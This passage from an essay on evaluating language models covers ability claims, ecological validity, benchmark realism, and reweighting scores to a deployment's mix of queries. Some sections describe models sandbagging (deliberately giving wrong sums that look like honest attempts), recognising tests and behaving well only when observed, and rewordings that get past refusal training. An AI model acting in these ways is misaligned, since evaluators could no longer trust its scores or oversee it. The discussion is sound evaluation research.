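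*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, points out that when a model succeeds at some tasks but unexpectedly fails at others, the failure may come from an extra demand in the task, a limit on computation, or interference between processes inside the network. So if a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" but 58 when the evaluator rewords the question, it may never have been adding, or it may have been adding until the new wording disrupted the process.

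The behavioural test always treats the first explanation as correct, which can distort the score. Suppose a model tries to add every time, gets 90 per cent of its sums right, and otherwise gives a random wrong number. An evaluator asks 1,000 sums and rewords each one once. Of the 900 right answers, about 810 will stay the same after the rewording. Of the 100 wrong answers, hardly any will, because the model would have to give the same random wrong number twice. Step 4 therefore discards nearly all the errors, and the model seems to add almost perfectly. A model that was right only half the time would also look nearly perfect, though only about 250 answers would remain. Only consistent errors, such as failing to carry, reliably remain after Step 4.

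Harding and Sharadin's advice to look at how many outputs step 4 rejects is a partial safeguard, since an evaluator should be suspicious if only 250 of 1,000 remain. It would be better to use the whole pattern of answers under one set of conditions to judge whether the model is trying to add. A model that makes random slips around the correct sums behaves very differently from one that repeats 57. An evaluator who decided that the model was adding throughout would then keep all 1,000 answers, including the wrong ones. Harding and Sharadin also say that settling what a model is doing may require examining its internal representations, which only people with access to the network can do.

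### Models that never try

Philosophers found a different fault in conditional analyses long before anyone applied them to models. The best-known counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer in 1968, and Kearl and Wallace retell it in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*. Mary has a pathological fear of red sweets, which remind her of drops of blood. If she tried to take one from the bowl, she would succeed, because she would try only if she were free of her fear. But her fear prevents her from even trying, so she cannot take a sweet even though the conditional is true.

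Harding and Sharadin describe the equivalent for models. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to discourage harmful ones. At present, the right prompt can usually get around this training, so the model keeps the ability and just tries less often. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It would be natural to say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that if it tried, it would succeed.

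The formula for the generic claim has the same problem, because the error rate among a model's attempts is undefined if the model never tries. If an evaluator counted "no failures" as a pass, a model that always returned a blank page would be judged able to do everything. The formula therefore also needs to require that the model try on at least some minimum share of the queries.

For a person to have an ability, Mandelkern and colleagues require an action that is "practically available" to her and would lead to the result if she tried it. They suggest an action is usually available if she could reasonably decide to do it. Kearl and Wallace object with the case of Mari, who has Mary's phobia but whose therapist has convinced her that she is normal. Mari could reasonably decide to take a sweet, but she still could not try. Kearl and Wallace think Mandelkern and colleagues can avoid the problem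 by letting availability depend on all the facts of the situation, including those Mari doesn't know.

Harding and Sharadin's version for language models does not involve reasonable decisions, so Mari doesn't pose a problem for it. On this version, an action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that would count as doing it. The perfectly trained model has almost no chance of producing such text, whatever the prompt, so it lacks the ability.

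This repair makes an ability depend on how likely the model is to use it, which the conditional analysis was meant to avoid. The best way to limit this problem is to consider the prompt under which the action is most likely, so that a model that refuses 999 prompts and complies with the thousandth still counts as able. An evaluator also has to set a minimum probability, since models that sample their words usually give every possible text some tiny probability, as UNIFORM does.

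Kearl and Wallace discuss another repair, from notes by the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, someone can do a thing if one of her basic actions would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. A basic action is one she performs without having to do anything else first. Something counts as an obstacle only if it would still prevent the action in slightly different circumstances. This account fits models rather well. A refusal that disappears when the user changes a few words is not an obstacle, but one that survived every such change would be, so the perfectly trained model would lack the ability.

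Kearl and Wallace's main objection applies to both Lewis's account and that of Mandelkern and colleagues. Both accounts explain what people can do in terms of simpler things they can do, such as trying or deciding, but neither explains what it is to be able to do those simpler things. Kearl and Wallace conclude that conditionals will probably never explain the nature of ability without assuming other abilities. They also say that an account of when ability claims are true may take some abilities for granted, and evaluators need only that kind of account. Less is left unexplained for a language model, because its basic actions are outputs of text, and anyone with access to the network can calculate how likely each one is.

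One objection does carry over to models. Following the philosopher Barbara Vetter, Kearl and Wallace argue that people do some things without trying to, as when an improviser responds to a partner on stage without deciding to. Harding and Sharadin's account requires so little for trying that a model's fluent reply can count as an attempt without any decision behind it. But a model can also cause results that its outputs were never directed at. If a medical chatbot invents a dose while attempting to answer a question, it misleads the patient, but the protocol would discard that output when testing whether the model can mislead people. For harms of this kind, the hospital needs to know how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose, whether or not it was trying to.

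## What is ecological validity, and when does a test need it?

Evaluators now say that a test has high ecological validity for a product if it takes its queries and conditions from that product. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term in the 1940s, meant something else by it and used another name for making experiments resemble life.

### Brunswik's two ideas

Brunswik was interested in how people and animals get by on unreliable cues. One cue to a tree's height, for example, is the size of its image in the eye, but that size also depends on the tree's distance. Across everything a person looks at in a day, taller objects probably cast larger images, but with many exceptions. Brunswik described such relations with a correlation coefficient, which he called the ecological validity of the cue, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its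 Problems*.

In this sense, ecological validity is a property of a cue in a particular environment, so the same cue can have high validity in one environment and low validity in another. The word "uncomfortable" may well be praise when a critic uses it about a film, but not when a cinema-goer uses it about her seat. Similarly, the word overlap that BERT relied on was a good cue in the original tests but a poor one in the examples that researchers wrote afterwards.

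Brunswik's other idea, representative design, is a rule for planning experiments. As Hammond (1998) puts it in *Representative Design*, researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists already applied this rule to the people they studied but ignored it for the situations they put those people in, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond's example is research on how accurately people judge each other's character. Researchers would recruit 50 to several hundred judges, too often have them judge a single person, and then report how well people in general judge other people in general.

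Model evaluators can make the same mistake. A test that uses one prompt for 1,000 queries still samples only one prompt, so it is weak evidence about what will happen when users write their own prompts.

To sample situations, a researcher needs some idea of how they differ, because nobody can draw a random sample of, say, all possible rat mazes. Hammond says she must name the features that would change the result if she ignored them. In 1939, Brunswik named one such feature, how reliably a choice earns a reward. In the mazes of the time, one choice always earned a reward and the other never did, whereas hardly anything in nature is so dependable. He made the rewards uncertain and found that this affected the rats' learning. The owner of the cinema app would similarly have to decide which features of her comments matter, such as their length, their spelling, or whether they are about the film.

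### How the meaning changed

By the late 1970s, psychologists were using "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembled everyday life, which is roughly what representative design was meant to achieve. Hammond did not know who had started this usage, but thought somebody had used the term casually about 25 years before he wrote. He found it ironic that a profession that had dismissed Brunswik's idea of representative design was now demanding it under the name of his other idea, ecological validity.

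There is little to gain from insisting on Brunswik's definition, since words change their meanings and evaluators need a word for resemblance. Holleman and colleagues' more serious complaint is that psychologists rarely say what has to resemble what. They found authors applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, data and even theories. Many wanted resemblance to "the real world", but the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner asked only that the environment the subjects experience have the properties the investigator supposes it has. By his definition, an unfamiliar laboratory is a good place to study how children react to unfamiliar places but a bad place to study how they behave at home.

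Psychologists argued about ecological validity before the term existed. At the end of the nineteenth century, E. L. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. A rival called Mills objected that one could not expect cats in small enclosures to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had found nothing concretely wrong with the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural."

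In 2001, Mark Schmuckler made such objections more precise by separating three dimensions on which an experiment may or may not be lifelike: the stimuli, the task or response, and the setting. Other psychologists then placed experiments on scales from artificial to natural and from simple to complex on each dimension. Holleman and colleagues doubt that anyone can combine these into an overall score, because what counts as simple depends on the observer. Vision scientists consider a Gabor patch, a blurred striped disc that they can describe with a formula, simpler than a photograph of zebras, but someone who has never seen a Gabor patch may find the photograph simpler.

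They advise psychologists to name the context they are studying instead of talking about "real-world attention". Psychologists would study cake-baking attention, waiting-room attention and garage-sale attention, and then find out what these have in common. The same advice would improve many announcements about models, because "works in the real world" is impossible to check without a specific context, such as "sorts the comments in this app".

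### One test on three dimensions

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. A model passes a problem if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Suppose a company wants to use GSM8K scores to choose a model for an app that helps ten-year-olds with their homework.

| Dimension | GSM8K | Homework app |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Complete problems, written for the test | Problems that pupils have half copied, some with a number missing |
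| Response | A short answer that matches exactly | An explanation that a ten-year-old can follow |
| Setting | Separate questions, with or without a calculator | A conversation, with follow-up questions |

The stimuli in the test are fairly close to those in the product, while the responses differ the most. A model could get every answer right and still explain long division in a way no child would understand. A low score is more informative here than a high one, since a model that keeps getting the answers wrong will probably not explain them well either. If the company were building a tool that prints answer sheets for teachers, the tool would need exact answers, and the same test would resemble the product much more closely.

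### Construct validity and external validity

Ecological validity is easy to confuse with two other kinds of validity. One is construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) discusses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K was recommended for probing "informal reasoning", but it also requires reading and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well may score low because it makes arithmetic mistakes. Similarly, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's success on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

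External validity is the extent to which a result also holds for other subjects, materials and settings. It often accompanies resemblance to real life, but neither guarantees the other. In 1897, Adolf Jost had people memorise nonsense syllables, a task very unlike everyday life. They recalled three times as much when he spread 24 repetitions over 12 days as when he fitted them into three days. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, note that later researchers found the same advantage of spacing in classrooms and among post office workers learning to type postcodes.

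The opposite happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. Other researchers rebuilt the collection using the original procedure, so the new test was about as similar to the old one as a test can be. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that models still did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new test. The ranking of the models stayed the same. ImageNet results are therefore much stronger evidence for how models rank at recognising images than for any particular error rate. A buyer who can accept no more than one mistake in twenty needs to know the error rate.

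Kvavilashvili and Ellis propose including generalisability in the definition of ecological validity, but they find that this leaves so little difference from external validity that they question whether psychology needed both terms. For models, it is more useful to separate resemblance from generalisability, because an evaluator can judge how closely a test resembles a product before anyone has used the product, but needs further results to find out whether the score carries over.

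### How realistic are benchmarks?

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024 for those that introduced a benchmark for language models. They filtered the papers by keyword, then had a language model and finally people screen them, which left 445. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, including whether a person would really use a model the way the benchmark does.

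| Kind of task | Example | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task | Turning a plain-language request into a database query | Under 10% |
| Partly real-world task | Shopping requests from real people, on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative task | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed task | Questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe | 40.7% |

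The shares overlap because one benchmark can contain several kinds of task. Constructed tasks were the only kind in 28.5 per cent of benchmarks.

The reviewers also recorded whether each paper compared its results with results from a more realistic setting, for example by comparing a model's score on medical exam questions with how well it supports doctors at work. They answered "no" 308 times, "yes" 23 times, and that the benchmark was itself realistic 119 times. Four answers fitted none of these categories. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2 per cent of papers made such a comparison, but this figure seems to include the 119. Without them it is about 5 per cent, so hardly any of these papers give direct evidence of how their scores relate to performance in real use.

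The count of 119 realistic benchmarks is also hard to reconcile with the table. Fewer than 45 of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so the reviewers must have applied the word "realistic" to at least 70 or so benchmarks with tasks that were only partly real, representative or constructed. Holleman and colleagues would expect this from a word without a fixed standard. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, averaging 0.524 across all questions on the 46 papers that two people read, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without going through a conference, and everything since 2024.

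Some newer tests measure their realism by checking whether people can tell their material from the real thing. *OSynth* (2026) uses invented meetings to test how well models understand workplace meetings. In each realism trial, people saw an excerpt from a real meeting next to an invented one and were asked which was invented. They chose correctly in 56.3 per cent of 378 trials, compared with 79.6 per cent of 54 trials using invented meetings from a simpler method. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so *OSynth*'s meetings were still slightly detectable.

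A similar measure, the realism win rate, is the share of comparisons in which a judge mistakes an artificial transcript for the real one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies it to tests that take over a real working session partway through and continue it artificially. Some of the real sessions used for comparison also contain misbehaviour, so a judge cannot identify the test by misbehaviour alone.

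Win rates do not always rank tests consistently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares two methods of generating artificial transcripts, Petri and DISH. On some tasks, Petri did better than DISH when the judge compared each with a real transcript, but DISH won when the judge compared the two directly. Possibly the transcripts were realistic in different respects, and the judge gave weight to different respects in different comparisons. If so, a single realism score has the same problem that Holleman and colleagues found in adding up Schmuckler's dimensions.

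Even a perfect win rate would not show whether the collection includes each kind of meeting about as often as it really occurs, which Brunswik cared about. Every invented meeting might pass for a real one while the collection contained far too many budget meetings, and a judge who sees one transcript at a time could not notice the excess.

### In defence of artificial tests

Many experimental psychologists told Hammond that they didn't want to generalise beyond their experiments, and he thought the argument had reached an impasse. Mook gave the best-known defence of their position in 1983. He argued that researchers often don't set out to predict everyday behaviour, and may instead be testing what a theory predicts for the laboratory or finding out what *can* happen, even if it rarely does.

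Mook's example was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which preferred an artificial mother covered in terry cloth to one made of wire mesh. Harlow wanted to know whether infants love their mothers only because mothers feed them, and the experiment counted against that theory. He wasn't predicting what wild monkeys would do, and no wild monkey will ever face this choice. In nature, the animal that feeds an infant monkey is also soft and warm, so watching wild monkeys couldn't have shown whether infants love their mothers only for the food or also for the softness and warmth.

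Natural queries have the same weakness when they are used as evidence about models. The café's orders could not show whether its model was adding or remembering, so an evaluator has to ask about prices that are not on the menu, which makes the test less like the café. Researchers also used artificial examples to show that BERT relied on crude rules, and Chen and colleagues looked for memorised repairs by testing models on software projects they had artificially renamed. A claim about a generic ability often needs artificial tests because it includes a claim about why the model succeeds.

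Mook's point that an experiment can be useful for showing what can happen also explains why a government worried about nerve agents should care about a single prompt that gets a model to help make them, even if that prompt is very unlike ordinary use.

Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, went further and argued that lifelike methods can hinder research. They were criticising a movement that wanted psychologists to study memory in daily life. One of its studies tested a woman's memory of a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia, with questions such as how many postcards she had sent and how many traveller's cheques she had cashed. She answered more accurately than people who had not been on the tour and had to guess, and Banaji and Crowder questioned what anyone had learnt from this.

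The example about pleasant memories is more worrying. Early researchers who asked people about real events, such as their Christmas holidays, tended to find that people remembered pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Those who used material made up in the laboratory tended to find that people remembered both better than neutral things. People may think back to a pleasant holiday more often, which alone would improve their memory of it, so the studies of real events could not separate the effect of pleasantness from the effect of repeated recall.

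Artificial methods have produced findings that hold outside the laboratory. Alan Baddeley and his colleagues found that people can repeat back fewer words when the words take longer to say. Other psychologists noticed that Welsh names for digits take longer to say than English ones. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would do worse on the digit-repeating part of an intelligence test, and fieldwork confirmed the prediction.

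Researchers in other fields have made similar arguments. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, argue that someone testing a theory should not try to maximise external validity in any single study. Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues, in *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, defend using simple animations to study what babies understand, arguing that researchers have to trade realism against accurate measurement. Evaluators of AI models face the same trade-off when they score answers. Multiple-choice questions rarely resemble what users ask, but free-text answers, which are closer to real use, are much harder to mark.

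### What the critics of the laboratory replied

Kvavilashvili and Ellis accuse Banaji and Crowder of attacking a position that nobody held by the end of the 1980s. Ulric Neisser, the movement's most prominent member, had written in 1976 that he did not want to end laboratory experiments. He wanted psychologists to study the variables that matter in ordinary life instead of those that are easy to control.

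They also observe that successes like Jost's are fairly rare, partly because memory researchers seldom check their laboratory findings elsewhere. Without such a check, a careful experiment with artificial materials gives no assurance that its result will generalise. Bean and colleagues' count of 23 comparisons suggests that the same is true of most benchmarks.

Stripping away context can also distort the measurement. Gunther, Anaya and Perez-Edgar (2022) argue that simplified laboratory tasks for infants may lack the context in which the behaviour normally occurs, which adds error when researchers draw conclusions about the infants from the results. Similarly, a model that has to answer in a rigid format, as 21.1 per cent of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* require, may fail because of the format. Artificial tests are therefore better at showing that a model has an ability than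 at showing that it lacks one, which is also how Harding and Sharadin's protocol treats success and failure.

The case for realism is much stronger when a claim is about a particular deployment. Doctors who assess patients with brain injuries need to know whether the patient can cook and shop alone, and have worried for years that abstract tests do not show this. They have responded by building tests around everyday tasks and by observing patients directly. The cinema app's owner is in the same position. She has no theory to test, and why the model succeeds does not matter to her as long as it keeps succeeding.

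Her test still need not copy the app in every detail. It has to match in the respects that affect the model's answers, so the colour of the buttons can differ but the instruction around each comment cannot. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to make this explicit. They treat validity as a property of an inference, not of a test, and write a valid inference as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here M(F) is the measured result for a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions that the inference needs, and I is the conclusion. For the app owner, M(F) might be the developer's 940 correct answers out of 1,000 film reviews, and I might be the conclusion that the model will sort at least nine in ten of her comments correctly. A would then have to include the assumptions that short, misspelt comments about seats are not much harder than film reviews, and that her instruction does not make the model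 less accurate. Neither assumption is safe, but she no longer needs them if she tests the model on a fair sample of her own comments with her own instruction.

The developer's test doesn't support her conclusion, but that doesn't make the test defective. It may support the developer's claim about film reviews very well. Describing a test as "ecologically valid" is therefore incomplete without naming the claim and the setting.

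### Models that recognise a test

Banaji and Crowder mocked the everyday-memory movement by inventing an "everyday chemistry movement", whose members wanted to study rising dough and rusting armour instead of using test tubes. *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991) replies that living beings, unlike inert chemicals, adapt to their surroundings and even choose them. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) similarly argues that whether the results of aggression experiments generalise depends less on how lifelike the laboratory looks than on what the subjects take the situation to mean.

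Models can respond differently when their input looks like a test. An evaluator could therefore match the product's queries and instructions closely and still get a misleading score because a small detail showed the model it was being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that need not imply consciousness.

The usual measure of how well a model can tell tests from real use is the AUROC. The model rates how likely each transcript is to be from a test, and the AUROC is the probability that it rates a random test transcript higher than a random transcript from real use. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a 2025 study of nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, in which the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents.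 *EvalDetectBench* itself tested 12 models on 13 more recent benchmarks and found values above 0.75.

These models were asked to rate transcripts, but a model in the middle of a test may never consider whether it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* deliberately does not address how often models consider this unprompted or whether they act on it. *Probing agent overeagerness* looks for unprompted suspicion by scanning every transcript for remarks that the situation seems artificial, but the scan misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down.

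*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. In all six models studied, whose parameters are public, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The networks therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, though the probe's success alone does not establish that the models use it.

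Recognising a test is different from behaving differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 public models, in which three measures diverged substantially: how well a model detected tests, how much its behaviour changed, and how far that behaviour could be controlled. The paper focuses on safety testing, where a model that behaves well only when observed would look safer than it is.

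Less is known about how recognising a test affects a model's scores on tests of ability. A high AUROC shows that a model can recognise tests, but not that its other scores are too high or too low. A model that detects a test might work more carefully, which could raise its score, or hold back, which could lower it. An evaluator could look for an effect by giving a model the same queries with and without the signs that mark them as a test. She would have to choose which signs to vary with care, because changing a prompt's format can alter a score even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

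If recognising a test makes a model more careful, an exam-like test will exaggerate how well it does in a product, but will still be good evidence of what it can do at its best. A model that deliberately underperforms is a greater problem for claims about generic ability. Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards outputs that were not attempts at the task, but it can miss deliberate failures that look like attempts. Suppose a model works out that 27 + 35 is 62 but answers 52, and makes the same kind of mistake in every sum that involves carrying. It will pass the test for trying, as will a model that never learnt to carry, and both will appear unable to add. To tell them apart, the evaluator would have to find a prompt that makes the first model answer 62, or find evidence inside the network that it had computed 62.

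## Which queries should the test contain?

The owner of the cinema app can test a model on her own comments. Many people who choose a model have only a published benchmark, and somebody else picked its mix of queries. The mix alone can change a score a great deal.

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly sorts 70 per cent of romantic-comedy reviews, perhaps because their writers are often sarcastic, and 95 per cent of all other reviews. In the benchmark, 20 per cent of the reviews are of romantic comedies, so the classifier scores

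$$0.2 \times 70\% + 0.8 \times 95\% = 90\%$$

A streaming service that specialises in romantic comedies then uses it on its own customers' reviews, where the share is 80 per cent:

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 75\%$$

The classifier and its success rate on each kind of review haven't changed, but it now makes two and a half times as many mistakes. With two kinds of query, the difference between the scores is the change in one kind's share multiplied by the gap in success rates, here 0.6 × 25 = 15 percentage points. A change in the mix therefore doesn't affect the score if the model handles both kinds equally well. An evaluator has to find which differences between queries affect success, as representative design also requires.

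### Correcting a score with weights

An evaluator who knows both mixes can work out the streaming service's score from the benchmark results. She weights each review by its kind's share of the deployment divided by its kind's share of the test. A romantic-comedy review gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and any other review gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

If the benchmark has 1,000 reviews, the classifier correctly labels 140 of the 200 reviews of romantic comedies and 760 of the other 800. With the weights, the 140 count as 560 and the 760 as 190, which makes 750 out of 1,000, or 75 per cent, as before.

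Statisticians call this importance weighting. Let *Q*(*q*) be how often query *q* occurs in the test, *Q_D*(*q*) how often it occurs in the deployment, and *m*(*q*) the model's average score on it. Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*q*) turns an average over the deployment into a weighted average over the test:

$$\sum_q Q_D(q)\,m(q) \;=\; \sum_q Q(q)\,\frac{Q_D(q)}{Q(q)}\,m(q)$$

The correction makes the result less precise, because 200 of the 1,000 reviews now determine four-fifths of the score. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move a result, rises from about 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points. If the benchmark had only ten romantic comedies, each would get a weight of 80, and one sarcastic review could move the estimate by 8 points.

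Evaluators can also study rare events by making them more common in the test and weighting the results to correct for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this method to models' answers instead of the queries. They altered the internal activity of several models to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. They matched the results of plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

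### When the weights fail

The formula divides by *Q*(*q*), so it cannot be used for kinds of query that the test doesn't contain. Suppose 30 per cent of the comments in the cinema app are about seats, the benchmark has no such comments, and the weighted score for everything else is 75 per cent. The model's overall accuracy could be from 52.5 per cent, if it gets every seat comment wrong, to 82.5 per cent, if it gets them all right.

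Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same argument about safety tests. A model that fails only on queries the test almost never includes can have a perfect test record and still fail almost constantly in a deployment where nearly all queries are of that kind. A clean record therefore puts no limit on failures in deployment without a further assumption about how the test queries relate to the deployment queries.

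The evaluator may also not know the deployment's mix of queries. If the streaming service knows only that romantic comedies will make up between 60 and 90 per cent of its reviews, the classifier's accuracy will be between 72.5 and 80 per cent. If it knows nothing about the mix, the range is 70 to 95 per cent. Customers can calculate these ranges if the developer publishes a separate success rate for each kind of query, but not if it publishes only the overall rate of 90 per cent.

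Finally, this weighting assumes that the model does equally well on romantic-comedy reviews from any source. The benchmark's reviews might be by newspaper critics and the service's by people typing on their phones. The 70 per cent figure could then be wrong for the service, and the weight of 4 would magnify the error.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how a model responds. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to deceive, and then estimated how likely several models were to comply. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original, but a 19 per cent chance with the most effective of the 25 rewordings. Wording probably matters less for film reviews than for requests that models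 learnt to refuse. Still, even a category limited to requests for the same thing was far too broad here for one wording to represent the others. Dividing queries more finely helps, but leaves fewer test items in each category.

### The items in the test and the population behind them

Even when no deployment is specified, a benchmark score can be interpreted in two ways. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

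Suppose a model always gets the same 80 questions right on a 100-question benchmark and the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent, however often the test is repeated. But if the questions are a random sample from a larger population, another sample could easily contain more hard ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across that population, runs from roughly 72 to 88 per cent, and only new questions can narrow it.

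A model could also score 80 per cent by having a four-in-five chance of answering each question correctly. Then repeating the same questions does help, because the uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency rather than the choice of questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes a real contrast of this sort. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks, reading small tables about penguins and judging whether arguments were valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions, so the choice of questions matters more for that score.

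NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the higher benchmark score is only weak evidence that a model would do better on new questions. Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model. This method often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

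Any such interval treats the questions as a sample from some population, and benchmark writers rarely draw them at random. They often write many prompts from one template, so that a model which fails on one will tend to fail on its neighbours. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts is worth about 274 independent ones.

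Asking the same thing repeatedly doesn't add queries either. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published test of an early model, Claude 2, which sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful answer. The 1,640 answers still covered only 328 prompts. The report also didn't state how many answers were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users because they receive individual answers.

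Even a very precise estimate of generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, so accuracy on comments about cinema seats would still need a separate test.

### Two safety benchmarks and 9,089 real queries

Kaur measured how much a test can differ from ordinary use by comparing two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The two sets, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), are widely used and contain requests that a safe model should refuse.

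One measure, TF-IDF, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare words. The other uses a small neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On both measures, a higher value means the texts are more similar.

| Comparison | Words (TF-IDF) | Meaning (neural) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
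| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either measure, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur also measured the distance between whole collections in two ways. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so agreement between them would not show that either resembles a deployment.

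Part of the gap in the table is expected, because a specialized collection, whether of harmful requests or tax questions, will be more like itself than like a million people's questions about recipes and homework. Distance between texts also doesn't show how much a model's success rate would change. The figures give an evaluator a reason not to assume that a refusal rate carries over to ordinary traffic, but they can't be used to correct that rate.

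Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from the queries of people trying to misuse a model. The benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary queries but closely resemble misuse queries, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

### Public chat logs

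Public logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are the easiest source of real queries because anyone can download them. WildChat's creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. People who accept such an offer may not be typical users, and a company's employees are unlikely to paste confidential contracts into a public dataset. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that public datasets lean towards casual use.

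Some benchmarks use such logs. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations, and Arena-Hard filters prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from different models. But real prompts don't guarantee a realistic test. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders rated benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction with users. Chatbot Arena received a 1 on four of them, including how a model deals with unclear requests and whether it keeps track of a conversation. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts from the same site, did so on only one of those four.

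Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that what a benchmark measures depends on how researchers construct it, not on where the data came from. Their scale is coarse, and the coders agreed only moderately about unclear requests, but the difference between the two benchmarks is large. Filtering also changes the mix of queries. A benchmark that keeps mainly hard prompts, as Arena-Hard's name suggests it does, may be better at separating strong models, but its average score no longer estimates a model's success on the site the prompts came from.

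### Developers' usage studies

Developers see far more queries than any public log contains, and some publish summaries. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) continuously sampled conversations with its Claude models, labelled them with automated classifiers, and published totals but not the conversations. In its chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 17 per cent of conversations mainly produced an explanation, 15 per cent a document or report, and 11 per cent personal or practical guidance.

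The right mix of queries depends on the product. People get explanations less often from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than from the chat products. The number of prompts can also differ for the same task. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A test with one-prompt requests for articles would match how people use Claude Code much better than how they use chat.

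A usage study gives the share of each kind of query in the deployment, which is the numerator of each importance weight. It doesn't provide queries to test on, and its categories may not be the ones an evaluator needs. For example, "explanation" covers both why the sky is blue and how a court interpreted a tax treaty, and a model may perform very differently on the two.

The frequency of a type of query is also a poor guide to its importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of the Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, but scientists in an accompanying survey rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A test that matches the query mix would estimate how often the model succeeds for these scientists,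 but not how much it helps their research.

The public can read the totals, but outsiders normally can't use the data to answer their own questions. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results without direct access to users' conversations.

### Replaying production traffic

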